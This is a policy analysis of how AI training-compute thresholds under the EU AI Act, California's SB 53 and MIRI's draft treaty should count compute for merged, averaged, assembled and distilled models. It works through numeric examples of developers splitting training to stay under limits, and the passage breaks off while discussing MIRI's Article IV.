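# Merging Separately Trained AI Models Under Training-Compute Limits

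## Training-compute limits and the ways models are combined

Model merging combines two or more already trained AI models into one. Developers usually average the models' weights, but sometimes they place the models side by side in a larger network. *Model Merging*, Wolfe's survey of the research, traces the idea to the mid-1990s. Interest grew sharply with large language models, because merging can combine the abilities of several models without another training run.

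The same saving in computation creates a problem for regulators. The European Union and California both identify the most advanced models by the amount of computation used to train them, and a draft international agreement would forbid training above a fixed amount. To apply these rules, regulators need a training-compute figure for every model. Merging models takes almost no computation, but training the original models may have taken a great deal, and it is not obvious how much of that should count toward the merged model's total.

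### Weights, training and FLOP

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers start with random weights and train the model on batches of text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. After each batch, they adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions of the next token. The first and longest stage, pre-training, uses trillions of tokens of general text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, more carefully chosen data, for instance to make it follow instructions or write better code. Post-training is a broader term that includes both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model's answers and adjust the weights to make higher-reward answers more likely.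 Every stage produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it and train the model further.

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations that its training used. For an ordinary language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

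C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backward to find how each weight should change takes about four. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, so each token takes 6 × 405 billion, or 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP. Pre-training on about 15.6 trillion tokens therefore takes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) apply the same rule to the model's supervised fine-tuning and get roughly 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the pre-training compute.

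Another method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed the chips achieved. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

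Regulators would presumably limit a model's capabilities directly if they could, but nobody can measure those capabilities until the model exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that by then it might be too late to contain a dangerous model. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, and its draft agreement is the strictest of the schemes discussed here.

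Compute has practical advantages as a basis for limits. Developers can estimate it before a run starts, and outsiders can check it from chip use without seeing how the model works. Using more compute costs more money, so a high threshold falls mainly on the best-funded companies. Compute also roughly tracks capability. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which next-token prediction error falls as training compute rises.

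Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold each year, and thinks the recent pace is faster. Even at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models every year.

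Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and performance. Erben and colleagues describe a model of 1.3 billion weights whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. They find that compute predicts average performance across many tasks fairly well, but performance on any single task poorly. This seems a serious weakness for safety purposes, since the worry is often about a single skill, such as help with a biological weapon. Lawmakers know that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

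A compute limit also has to specify what counts toward the total. Developers run experiments that they discard, generate training text with other models, and build new models out of old ones. Erben and colleagues note that no standard measurement method covers all these designs. They also warn that any definition a regulator adopts creates an incentive to build models that technically comply with it but defeat its purpose. If the count ignored merging, and merging worked well enough, developers near a limit would have a reason to merge models just to stay under it, apart from any engineering benefit.

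### The thresholds in force and in draft

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider may challenge the presumption by arguing that its model lacks such capabilities. The Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

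Many people expected the 10^25 threshold to change. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available models exceeded it in April 2025 and forecast that between 103 and 306 would by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it had not committed to doing so. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the threshold at 10^25, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the new text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

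California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. The law addresses catastrophic harm, including the death or serious injury of 50 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

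MIRI's draft, which is not law anywhere, sets far lower limits. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and be monitored, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, including for models that predate the agreement, though people could keep using those models whatever their size. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars and notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, already exceeds that threshold. MIRI calls its figures a best guess at where to begin, and the draft allows for changing them.

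Miscounting a merged model's training compute has very different consequences under these schemes. Under the EU and California rules, a mistake means that a developer either neglects required duties or performs unnecessary ones. Under an agreement like MIRI's, it means that a forbidden model exists or a harmless one is banned. Precision about merging therefore matters most in a treaty that bans models.

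### Ways to combine trained models

**Weight averaging** is the simplest method. The models being merged, called parents, must have the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the others. Each weight of the merged model is the mean of the corresponding weights in the parents, or a weighted mean if the developer wants one parent to have more influence. Most parents are branches, which are copies of a single earlier model (their common ancestor) that have each been trained further separately. Wolfe describes a well-known version called a model soup. Developers often fine-tune many copies of a model with different settings and keep only the best one. To make a soup, they average the copies instead. In some versions, they include a copy only if it improves the merged model's performance on held-out test data.

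Averaging the weights of five models takes less compute than training one of them on a single token. If each model has 70 billion weights, the merge takes four additions and one division per weight, or 3.5 × 10^11 operations in total. Training one such model on one token takes six operations per weight, or 4.2 × 10^11. A developer who tries many recipes will use more compute to test them, but running one merged model over a million tokens of test text takes about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of the 10^24 limit.

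**Ensembles** keep the models separate and create no new set of weights. The developer can run several models on the same question and average their predictions or pick the best answer, or can send each question to whichever model is likely to handle it well. Averaging the predictions of five models means running all five every time, whereas a model made by averaging their weights takes no more compute to run than one of the five.

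**Assembly as a mixture of experts** keeps the parents' weights but puts them inside one network. A mixture of experts contains several sub-networks, the experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. Many developers train such networks from scratch, but they can also build one from finished models by installing layers from each parent as experts, averaging or sharing the remaining layers, and training the router. The result is much larger than any parent, but the compute needed to run it increases by a smaller proportion because most experts aren't used for any given token. When a developer trains such a network further, N in the formula counts only the weights active for each token, not all the weights in the file.

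**Upcycling** starts from a single parent model that is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. The developer copies some of its layers several times, treats the copies as experts, adds a router and resumes training. The experts are identical at first and diverge as the router sends them different tokens. A substantial part of the compute upcycling requires may go to the training after the copying. A developer can also combine the two techniques by assembling experts from several parents and then training the whole network at length.

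**Distillation** transfers capability by training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. These outputs may be finished text or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Distillation doesn't copy weights, so the two models can have quite different architectures. The student needs its own training run, which a regulator can count in the usual way, but its capability may owe a great deal to the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation is not merging in the sense used here, though it raises a similar question about inherited compute.

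### Five branches under a limit of 10^24

Suppose a treaty forbids training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A developer trains a common ancestor, a model of 70 billion weights, with 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which by the formula is enough for about 950 billion tokens. The developer then makes five copies and trains each on different material, such as computer code, mathematics or biology, using another 5 × 10^23 FLOP per branch, or about 1.2 trillion tokens. Including the ancestor's training, each branch has used 9 × 10^23 FLOP, so all five are under the limit.

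(MIRI's separate cap on post-training would catch these branches if their extra training counted as post-training. The example leaves that cap out, to keep to the effect of a single limit.)

The developer then averages the five branches, which takes 3.5 × 10^11 operations, a negligible amount in any total. Together, the ancestor and the branches have used 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6.9 trillion tokens, whereas a single lawful run of a model this size would have had to stop at 2.4 trillion tokens.

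It is unclear how much training compute the treaty should count for the merged model. If an inspector adds up the compute behind each of the five parents, the total is 4.5 × 10^24, or 4.5 times the limit. But no single training run exceeds 5 × 10^23, which is half the limit. Both calculations are correct, and their results differ by a factor of nine, far more than any error in measuring the compute.

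## The case for counting the parents' compute in full

The inspector who arrived at 4.5 × 10^24 was applying the summed-parent rule, which counts a merged model's training compute as the sum of its parents' training compute. The European Union has already adopted a rule of this kind, in an annex on measuring compute in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued two weeks before the AI Act's duties for such models took effect. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to impose fines since August 2026.

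### Paragraph 121 and the paragraphs around it

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to "cumulative" computation. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends that to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples, but does not mention merging. In paragraph 119 of its guidelines, the European Commission generalizes the recital, stating that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

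Paragraph 121 applies this to merged models. When a developer creates a model by merging or averaging weights, "the training compute used to train the combined model weights should be included". The same goes for a model that starts from existing weights. The training compute of a fine-tuned model therefore includes that of the model it started from, an upcycled network's includes that of its dense parent, and a mixture of experts assembled from finished models includes that of each of them. Each parent's compute counts in full, whether its weight in the average is 1% or 50%. An ensemble seems to fall outside the paragraph because it keeps its models' weights separate.

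Paragraph 121 mentions only cumulative training compute, one of two measures the Commission defines in paragraph 118. The Commission uses this measure to decide whether a model passes the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For other models, it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". It is therefore unclear whether the compute of two small parents should be added together when deciding whether the merged model passes the 10^23 threshold for being a general-purpose model at all.

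The European Commission changed the wording before adoption. In its April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), it described combining "a number of smaller models", gave mixture of experts as its example, and asked providers to include the compute that trained "the original models". The final text gives weight merging and averaging as examples instead, though its broader phrase about integrating existing weights still seems to cover assembly.

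The Commission does not appear to have changed the paragraph since. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated July 18, 2025, and lists no revised version. A client update from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, probably by mistake, since it describes the same 10^23 test and reports nothing new on merging. The counting rules could still change. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission's list for the year included a review of the compute threshold.

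### Counting a model's whole causal history

Anthony Aguirre proposes a broader rule in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Aguirre wants a legal cap of 10^27 FLOP on training and uses a "compute causal graph" to define what counts toward it. The graph for a model's output contains every earlier computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. A model's training compute is the total of all computations in its graph, including data preparation. If another model produced some of the data, the count continues back through that model's training and stops only where a human has significantly changed the input. The rule counts a computation if there is doubt about whether to include it.

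Aguirre gives no example of merging, but under the definition every parent's compute counts, because changing any parent's training would change its weights, and therefore the average and the outputs. A common ancestor's training run counts only once, however many branches came from it, because the graph is a set of computations. Under this proposal, the broadest of them, the five-branch model comes to 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the lower of the two possible sums.

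The compute used to train discarded models may also count. Aguirre leaves out trial models that a human looked at and rejected, and the Commission likewise leaves out compute that helped only through lessons learned by humans. In a selective model soup, however, a program may choose which fine-tuned copies to keep. A rejected copy could have changed the result, and no human judged it, so its training would seem to count under Aguirre's definition. A developer who trained fifty copies and kept five might have to report the compute for all fifty.

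If a model's compute includes everything in its causal history, it is hard to know where to stop counting. Much of the text on the web now comes from language models, and a developer who trains on web pages cannot trace the computation behind each one. A treaty could fix a starting date and ignore everything computed before it, but that would not help with text that models have written since. Causal history is therefore easier to defend as a description of what a regulator would like to know than as a reporting requirement for developers.

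### How California counts earlier work

SB 53 also adds up the compute from successive stages, but it seems to have been written for a single line of descent. The definition, as Orrick summarizes it, refers to one original run and one model: "the original training run" and later modifications "applied to the model".

Suppose a developer averages two models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. If both original runs count, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold of 10^26. The developer could argue that averaging only modified the first model and took almost no computation, so the total is still 6 × 10^25. The definition doesn't clearly rule out either calculation. The law's duties also fall on whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, and it isn't obvious that someone who only averages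 two files has trained anything.

An earlier California bill would have counted less compute. Under SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, a model made by fine-tuning a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a legislative analysis, the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*. That test counted only new compute, and averaging uses so little that it could never reach the threshold, however much compute went into training the parents.

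### What adding the parents achieves

The main attraction of the summed-parent rule is that an inspector can apply it by adding up the parents' training compute, without knowing how good the merged model is. The European Commission chose compute as its measure partly because it did not think anyone could list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. Predicting the result of a merge is, if anything, harder than predicting the result of a training run, because the result depends on how the parents relate to each other and on the merging recipe.

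Adding up the parents' compute also introduces little error. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and if five parents' figures are each within 30%, their sum is too. But the inspector needs all five figures and must know that there were five parents, which a file of averaged weights does not show.

A second argument concerns incentives. Let L be the legal limit, A the compute of the common ancestor, B the further compute of each branch and n the number of branches. If merging adds nothing to the count, the developer only has to keep each branch legal:

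A + B ≤ L

The compute that went into the merged model is A + nB, and it has no ceiling, because the developer can always add branches. With twenty branches instead of five, the example from the previous section reaches 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times the limit, and every individual model is still lawful. If the inspector adds up the parents' compute and counts the ancestor once, the condition becomes:

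A + nB ≤ L

This is the budget the developer would have had for a single run, so splitting the work gains no extra compute. If the inspector counts the ancestor's compute again for each branch, the condition is n(A + B) ≤ L, and splitting leaves the developer with less compute than a single run would. Either way of counting removes the reason to merge models just to stay under a limit.

Supporters can also say that the rule errs on the side of caution, which a regulator worried about a catastrophe should prefer. If merging uses the parents' compute less efficiently than joint training would have, the merged model should be no more capable than a single model trained with the summed compute. Erben and colleagues expect that merged capability will not rise in proportion to that sum. The rule will therefore sometimes treat a mediocre model as a powerful one, but will rarely do the reverse.

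If counting the parents' compute in full overrates a weak merged model, the harm depends on whether the developer can contest the result. In the EU, a provider can challenge the presumption of systemic risk with benchmark results, or even forecasts of them, although it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. A treaty that bans models above a limit has no easy equivalent. The best evidence that a merged model is weak comes from testing it, and by then the developer has already made the model that the treaty forbids. The argument that overcounting does little harm because it can be corrected afterward is therefore somewhat weaker for a ban.

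### The five branches under paragraph 121

Under the summed-parent rule, the merged model from the five-branch example exceeds the 10^24 limit by a factor of either 4.5 or 2.9, depending on a question that paragraph 121 leaves open.

On one reading, the paragraph applies twice. Each branch began from the ancestor's weights, so its total includes the ancestor's compute and comes to 9 × 10^23. The merged model combines five such branches, so its total is five times that, or 4.5 × 10^24. Each step follows the text, and a provider who kept a running total for every model would get this figure.

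The other reading counts only the computation that physically took place. The paragraph refers to the compute "used to train" the combined weights, and the ancestor's 4 × 10^23 operations happened only once, so the total is 2.9 × 10^24 operations. A single count also fits better with the general rule in paragraph 119, to count all the compute that contributed, because copying a file contributes no new compute.

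Paragraph 23 of the guidelines offers some further support. There the European Commission names merging weights as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. On that view, the ancestor, the five branches and their average are all stages of a single model, and it would be odd to count the compute for its first stage five times. But this only helps when one provider did all the work. Different considerations apply when someone else modifies the model, and paragraph 23 does not treat parents from separate pre-training runs as one model.

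The single count therefore seems the better reading, but this is an inference from neighboring paragraphs. The two totals differ by a factor of about 1.55, which is more than the 30% measurement error the Commission allows. With three times as much compute throughout, five branches would total 8.7 × 10^24 under the single count and 1.35 × 10^25 under the other reading, and the EU's threshold lies between these totals. A treaty would need to specify which count applies.

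### Capability that passes without being counted

The most serious objection to the summed-parent rule comes from paragraph 122 of the guidelines, where the Commission lists compute that providers may leave out. The list includes unsurprising items, such as safety testing and failed experiments, but also the compute used to train the teacher in distillation and to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. A provider can therefore leave the teacher's training out of the student's total, however much ability the student takes from the teacher.

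Instead of averaging the five branches, their developer could have each one write 100 billion tokens of text in its specialty. At two operations per weight for each token, the writing takes 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP per branch, or 7 × 10^22 for all five. The developer then trains a fresh copy of the ancestor on the resulting 500 billion tokens, which takes 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Under the guidelines, the ancestor's 4 × 10^23 FLOP counts because the student started from its weights. The compute used to write the text also counts, provided the developer keeps the text private. Under paragraph 120, if a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The student's total is 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under a limit of 10^24 but excludes the 2.5 × 10^24 that went into the branches. Aguirre's rule, which expressly includes the larger model behind a distilled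 one, would put the same student at about 3.2 × 10^24.

Developers evidently think the student absorbs enough of what the branches know to justify the expense, though it may well not absorb all of it. *GPAI Consultation*, the German research-information institute FIZ Karlsruhe's reply to the Commission's consultation, pointed to Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a large model that exists specifically to train smaller ones. The institute complained that nobody could tell whether distillation counted toward the limit. The Commission's draft did not exclude distillation, and the final text resolved the uncertainty in the developers' favor.

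The European Commission leaves the compute used to generate public synthetic data out of the count because such data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This reason is persuasive for text that a developer scrapes from the web without knowing who or what wrote it. It is less persuasive for a data set that the developer knows is synthetic, and even less so for one that the developer generated and then published. In the example, publishing the branches' text would take another 7 × 10^22 off the total. But generating text takes little compute compared with training, so this gap matters much less than the one for teachers.

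The European Commission gives no reason for leaving out the teacher's training compute. The most likely reason is that providers may not know the figure. In the consultation draft, the Commission acknowledged that a provider using text from another company's model may be unable to work out how much compute went into generating it, and the teacher's training compute would often be at least as hard to discover. But someone who merges downloaded weights may know just as little about the compute used to train them, and paragraph 121 still requires an estimate. Lack of information also doesn't explain why the exclusion applies when one company trained both teacher and student.

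Erben and colleagues suggest a principle that might work better. They would exclude the compute used to make standard data sets, because other developers can reuse them, which makes them a transferable resource rather than part of the investment in one particular model. A teacher's outputs can be reusable in this way, but so can a file of weights, which anyone can copy and build on. If reusability were enough to exclude the compute behind a data set, it would also exclude the compute behind a published parent model, and paragraph 121 would have to be dropped as well.

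A better defense is that a student model has its own training run, and limiting that run restricts how much the student can learn. An averaged model has no such run, so if its parents' compute does not count, nothing does. This explains why a regulator might insist on counting the parents' compute but not the teachers'. Under the AI Act this compromise is tolerable, since the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, whatever its compute.

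Summing the parents' compute still does not remove the gain from splitting a run. The developer in the example split the work five ways and used an extra 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP to combine the results into one lawful model by distillation. A treaty that left existing large models in use, as MIRI's draft would, could widen the gap, because those models could serve as teachers unless the treaty separately forbade it. Merging should still be counted, but a summed-parent rule closes only the route around a limit that takes the least compute, and leaves open one that takes more. A treaty relying on compute alone would have to count teachers as well, at least where the developer knows which model the training data came from.

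## The case for counting shared compute once, or only the largest parent

A regulator can account for merging without counting every parent model's training compute in full. Under the count-once rule, the regulator adds up the parents' compute but includes that of a common ancestor only once. Under the more lenient largest-parent rule, the regulator counts only the parent that used the most compute. Erben and colleagues recommend both rules, for different kinds of merged model, in their study for the Joint Research Centre.

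### Compute that reaches the final weights

By default, they count all computation "directly contributing to parameter updates" in the deployed model. In doubtful cases, a developer counts computation if it directly updated the final model's weights, or if it created inputs that were specific to this model and depended on its state at the time.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, shows why Erben and colleagues ask about inputs. For each move, the program used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search through possible continuations and only about 10^11 to learn from the result. The search changed no weights, but its results suited the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training a different program. Erben and colleagues therefore count the search compute, which makes the total more than 500 times the compute used for weight updates alone.

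Every parent of an averaged model passes this test, because its training produced weights that went into the final model. Discarded branches fail it, so the rejected copies in a model soup do not count, although Aguirre's causal graph seems to include them.

Erben and colleagues add an exception to the default for small operations. Operations that together use less than 20% of a model's training compute need no detailed tracking, and apparently need not be included in the total either, unless the regulator asks for them. They base the 20% on measurement error. They want developers to estimate compute both from chip use and from the model's size and data, then take the geometric mean. When the two estimates differ by the typical factor of 1.4, the mean is about 18% above the lower one (√1.4 ≈ 1.18), which they round up to 20%.

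This seems a weak basis for leaving things out. An omission always lowers the total, whereas measurement errors can go either way. A developer whose model used 1.25 times the legal limit could leave out a fifth of the compute and land exactly on the limit. The cut-off is also large enough to cover important training. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so a developer could then have left out everything else. More recently, DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for the post-training that improved its reasoning.

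Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, reached a similar figure by looking at capability. They recommended that the United States, under a now-defunct executive order, count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because fine-tuning raised performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reached 14.4%. This basis is easier to defend than measurement error, although a single skill can improve a great deal with much less fine-tuning, as the small model with the improved mathematics score showed.

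The 20% cut-off applies to all the omitted operations together, which matters for merging. In the five-branch example, the ancestor's training is 14% of the 2.9 × 10^24 total and each branch's further training is 17%. If the cut-off applied to each run separately, the developer could leave out all six runs. Under the combined limit, the developer can leave out at most one, and the total is still at least 2.4 × 10^24.

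### Averages, ensembles and fused models

Erben and colleagues apply the count-once rule to averaged models, including averages of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in one training run. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints at equal intervals during a run of 10^24 FLOP. The first took 10^23 FLOP to train, the second 2 × 10^23, and so on up to 10^24 for the last. Adding these figures gives 5.5 × 10^24, although the run used only 10^24. Each checkpoint includes all the training of the one before, so only the compute added since the previous checkpoint should count.

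Checkpoint averaging probably provides the best argument for the count-once rule. It takes little compute and is already common among leading developers, and no sensible regulator would treat a lawful run as five times larger because the developer averaged some saved files.

The same reasoning covers branches trained on different data, so the five in the example come to 2.9 × 10^24.

Erben and colleagues give two other reasons not to count every parent's compute in full. Merging brings diminishing returns, so the full sum overstates what the merged model can do. A strict sum may also discourage a useful technique, since some leading developers, including Meta, routinely merge parallel training branches.

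These reasons fit the count-once rule rather poorly, because the rule removes only duplicated compute. If two parents have no common ancestor, the rule gives the full sum, yet the example given of compute accumulating faster than capability is a merger of two independently trained models. Ordinary training also has diminishing returns, so to justify a discount on the branches' own compute, a developer would have to show that the merged model falls well short of one trained jointly with the same total. The count-once rule doesn't require that evidence, because the ancestor was trained only once.

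An ensemble adds nothing to the compute count, because combining outputs doesn't change any weights. Erben and colleagues also think ensembles mostly make better use of what their members can already do. If no member has high-impact capabilities, the ensemble probably has none either.

They are stricter about multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. If a developer trains a text model and an image model separately and fuses them before release, the compute of both counts. A text model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and an image model trained with 4 × 10^24 would together exceed the EU's threshold, though neither does alone. Some developers instead add image capabilities to a finished text model while freezing some of its weights, which leaves them unchanged. Each frozen weight still requires about four operations per token in the later training, instead of six, and those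 operations also count.

### Ten models in one network

For a mixture of experts assembled from finished models, Erben and colleagues recommend recording only the compute of the largest parent. In their example, ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, are combined into one network. The sum is 10^26 FLOP, but they would record 10^25. They compare the network to an ensemble because it uses its parents' existing abilities and does not necessarily create new ones.

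They acknowledge that the parents' training meets their own test for inclusion, so the rule is an exception to the default. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. With one parent of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and nine of 9 × 10^24, the recorded figure would be 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold, although the ten models took 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total to train. They keep the rule because it is practical. They say they know of no evidence that merging would become a common way around thresholds or that it saves compute, and that regulators might have to return to adding the parents' compute together if developers exploited the rule.

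Counting only the largest parent is practical because someone who merges downloaded models needs to confirm only that the largest was under the limit. Merging models that were all under the limit can never produce one that exceeds it. But a developer who trains several branches from a common ancestor then only has to keep each branch under the limit, as if merging did not count at all.

The lack of evidence is not very reassuring either. A company that can afford ten runs of nearly 10^25 FLOP can probably also afford to comply with the EU's testing and reporting duties, but a treaty that banned larger runs would give developers a much stronger reason to combine smaller ones.

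In the five-branch example, the branches tie as the largest parent, at 9 × 10^23 FLOP each. A developer who assembles them as a mixture of experts is therefore within the 10^24 limit, while one who averages them is at 2.9 times the limit. This looks backwards, because if either result is more capable, it is more likely to be the assembled network, which keeps the experts separate instead of blending them into a single set of weights.

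### When two rules apply to one model

Some models fall under both rules because they are both averaged models and mixtures of experts. A language model alternates between attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In Branch-Train-MiX, the developer averages the branches' attention layers, keeps their feed-forward layers as experts, and trains the resulting network further. Excluding that final training, the training compute counted for the five branches is 2.9 × 10^24 under one rule, which is above the legal limit, and 9 × 10^23 under the other, which is below it.

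Splitting the count by layer would give a figure with little meaning, because developers train all the layers together and each layer's weights depend on what the other layers were computing during training. For example, if a quarter of each branch's weights were in attention layers, an inspector would add a quarter of 2.9 × 10^24 to three quarters of 9 × 10^23 and get 1.4 × 10^24.

Multimodal models raise the same problem. If a developer built a mixture of experts from a text model and an image model, Erben and colleagues would add the parents' compute if they classed the result as a fused model, but count only the largest parent's if they classed it as a mixture of experts. Their default does not explain why compute should be summed across text and images but not across code and mathematics.

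A developer could exploit the difference by first assembling the five branches as a mixture of experts, averaging every layer except the experts. The recorded figure for this model is 9 × 10^23. The developer then averages the experts and discards the router. The resulting file is identical to a plain average of the five branches, but an inspector working from the recorded figure would see a single lawful parent. The inspector would have to go back to the original training runs to arrive at 2.9 × 10^24.

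Erben and colleagues end with an annex of model guidance for regulators, which doesn't resolve the conflict. It repeats the rules for averaged and multimodal models but omits the largest-parent rule, so a regulator who adopted only the annex would have no reason to make an exception for the ten models.

### How the Commission and the industry count

According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), its outside experts worked closely with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, from September 2024 to June 2025, and this work informed the Commission's guidelines. The Centre published the study in October 2025, about three months after the guidelines came out.

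For mixtures of experts, however, paragraph 121 of the guidelines (AI Office, 2025) has no exception that would let a provider count only the largest parent, so the ten models would count as 10^26. The guidelines don't contain the 20% cut-off either, and their 30% error margin allows for uncertainty but does not permit a provider to leave out compute it knows about. The checkpoint example is another reason to read paragraph 121 as counting a common ancestor once, since a provider who averaged ten checkpoints might otherwise have to report 5.5 times the compute the run used.

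The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an association of leading AI developers, is also stricter than the study. If a developer combines several independently trained models and then trains the result further, the Forum treats it as one model "with all the resulting computation". Models that have never trained together, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter, remain separate. A Branch-Train-MiX network would therefore count as one model, presumably including the compute of every branch. The two approaches conflict on this point, although Erben and colleagues describe theirs as generally in line with the Forum's and mention differences only on side issues such as reporting timelines.

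The Forum's test leaves plain averaging unresolved. The averaged model has had no joint training, but it isn't a system of separate models either. For the five branches, the three sets of guidance give the following totals, before any training after the merge:

| Method | Erben and colleagues | AI Office | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 9 × 10^23 for each model | Probably 9 × 10^23 for each model | 9 × 10^23 for each model |
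| Weight averaging | 2.9 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24, or 4.5 × 10^24 if the ancestor counts five times | Unclear |
| Mixture of experts with further training | 9 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^24, or 4.5 × 10^24 if the ancestor counts five times | Presumably 2.9 × 10^24 |

Pistillo and Villalobos do not list merging among their loopholes, but their treatment of related techniques suggests another way to count. They want regulators to take account of the compute a technique saves. They estimate that training a model to learn from an earlier one saves up to a factor of about ten, and that model expansion, in which a developer enlarges an existing model and continues training it, saves 20–76%.

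For merging, the correction would probably go the other way. An inspector would start from 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and reduce it to the compute of a single run that would have produced an equally capable model. A regulator would most like to have this figure, but the range for model expansion shows how hard it is to get. With a 20% saving, 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to 1.25 × 10^24 of ordinary training, and with a 76% saving, to 4.2 × 10^24. A legal limit shouldn't depend on such an uncertain correction. A treaty would do better to count every distinct training run once, for both averaged and assembled models, and accept that this will overrate some of them.

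## The case for limiting each training run and the chips behind it

A treaty could also regulate the training of the original models rather than the merged model. Under the per-run rule, the legal limit applies to each training run separately, and merging adds nothing to the count. The fullest treaty text of this kind is MIRI's draft, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) with a commentary on each of its fifteen articles. Neither the articles nor the commentary mentions merging models, and no article requires inspectors to add one run's compute to another's.

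Later versions have not filled the gap. The paper Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference refers readers to the 2025 text for the articles themselves, and MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, repeats the same limits. The treatment of a merged model therefore depends on definitions MIRI wrote for other purposes.

### What counts as a training run

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". The definition covers ordinary training, which is gradient-based, as well as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains a model repeatedly with different settings to find the best ones.

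Averaging five finished models optimizes nothing, so a plain average is probably not a training run, and Article IV does not apply to it.

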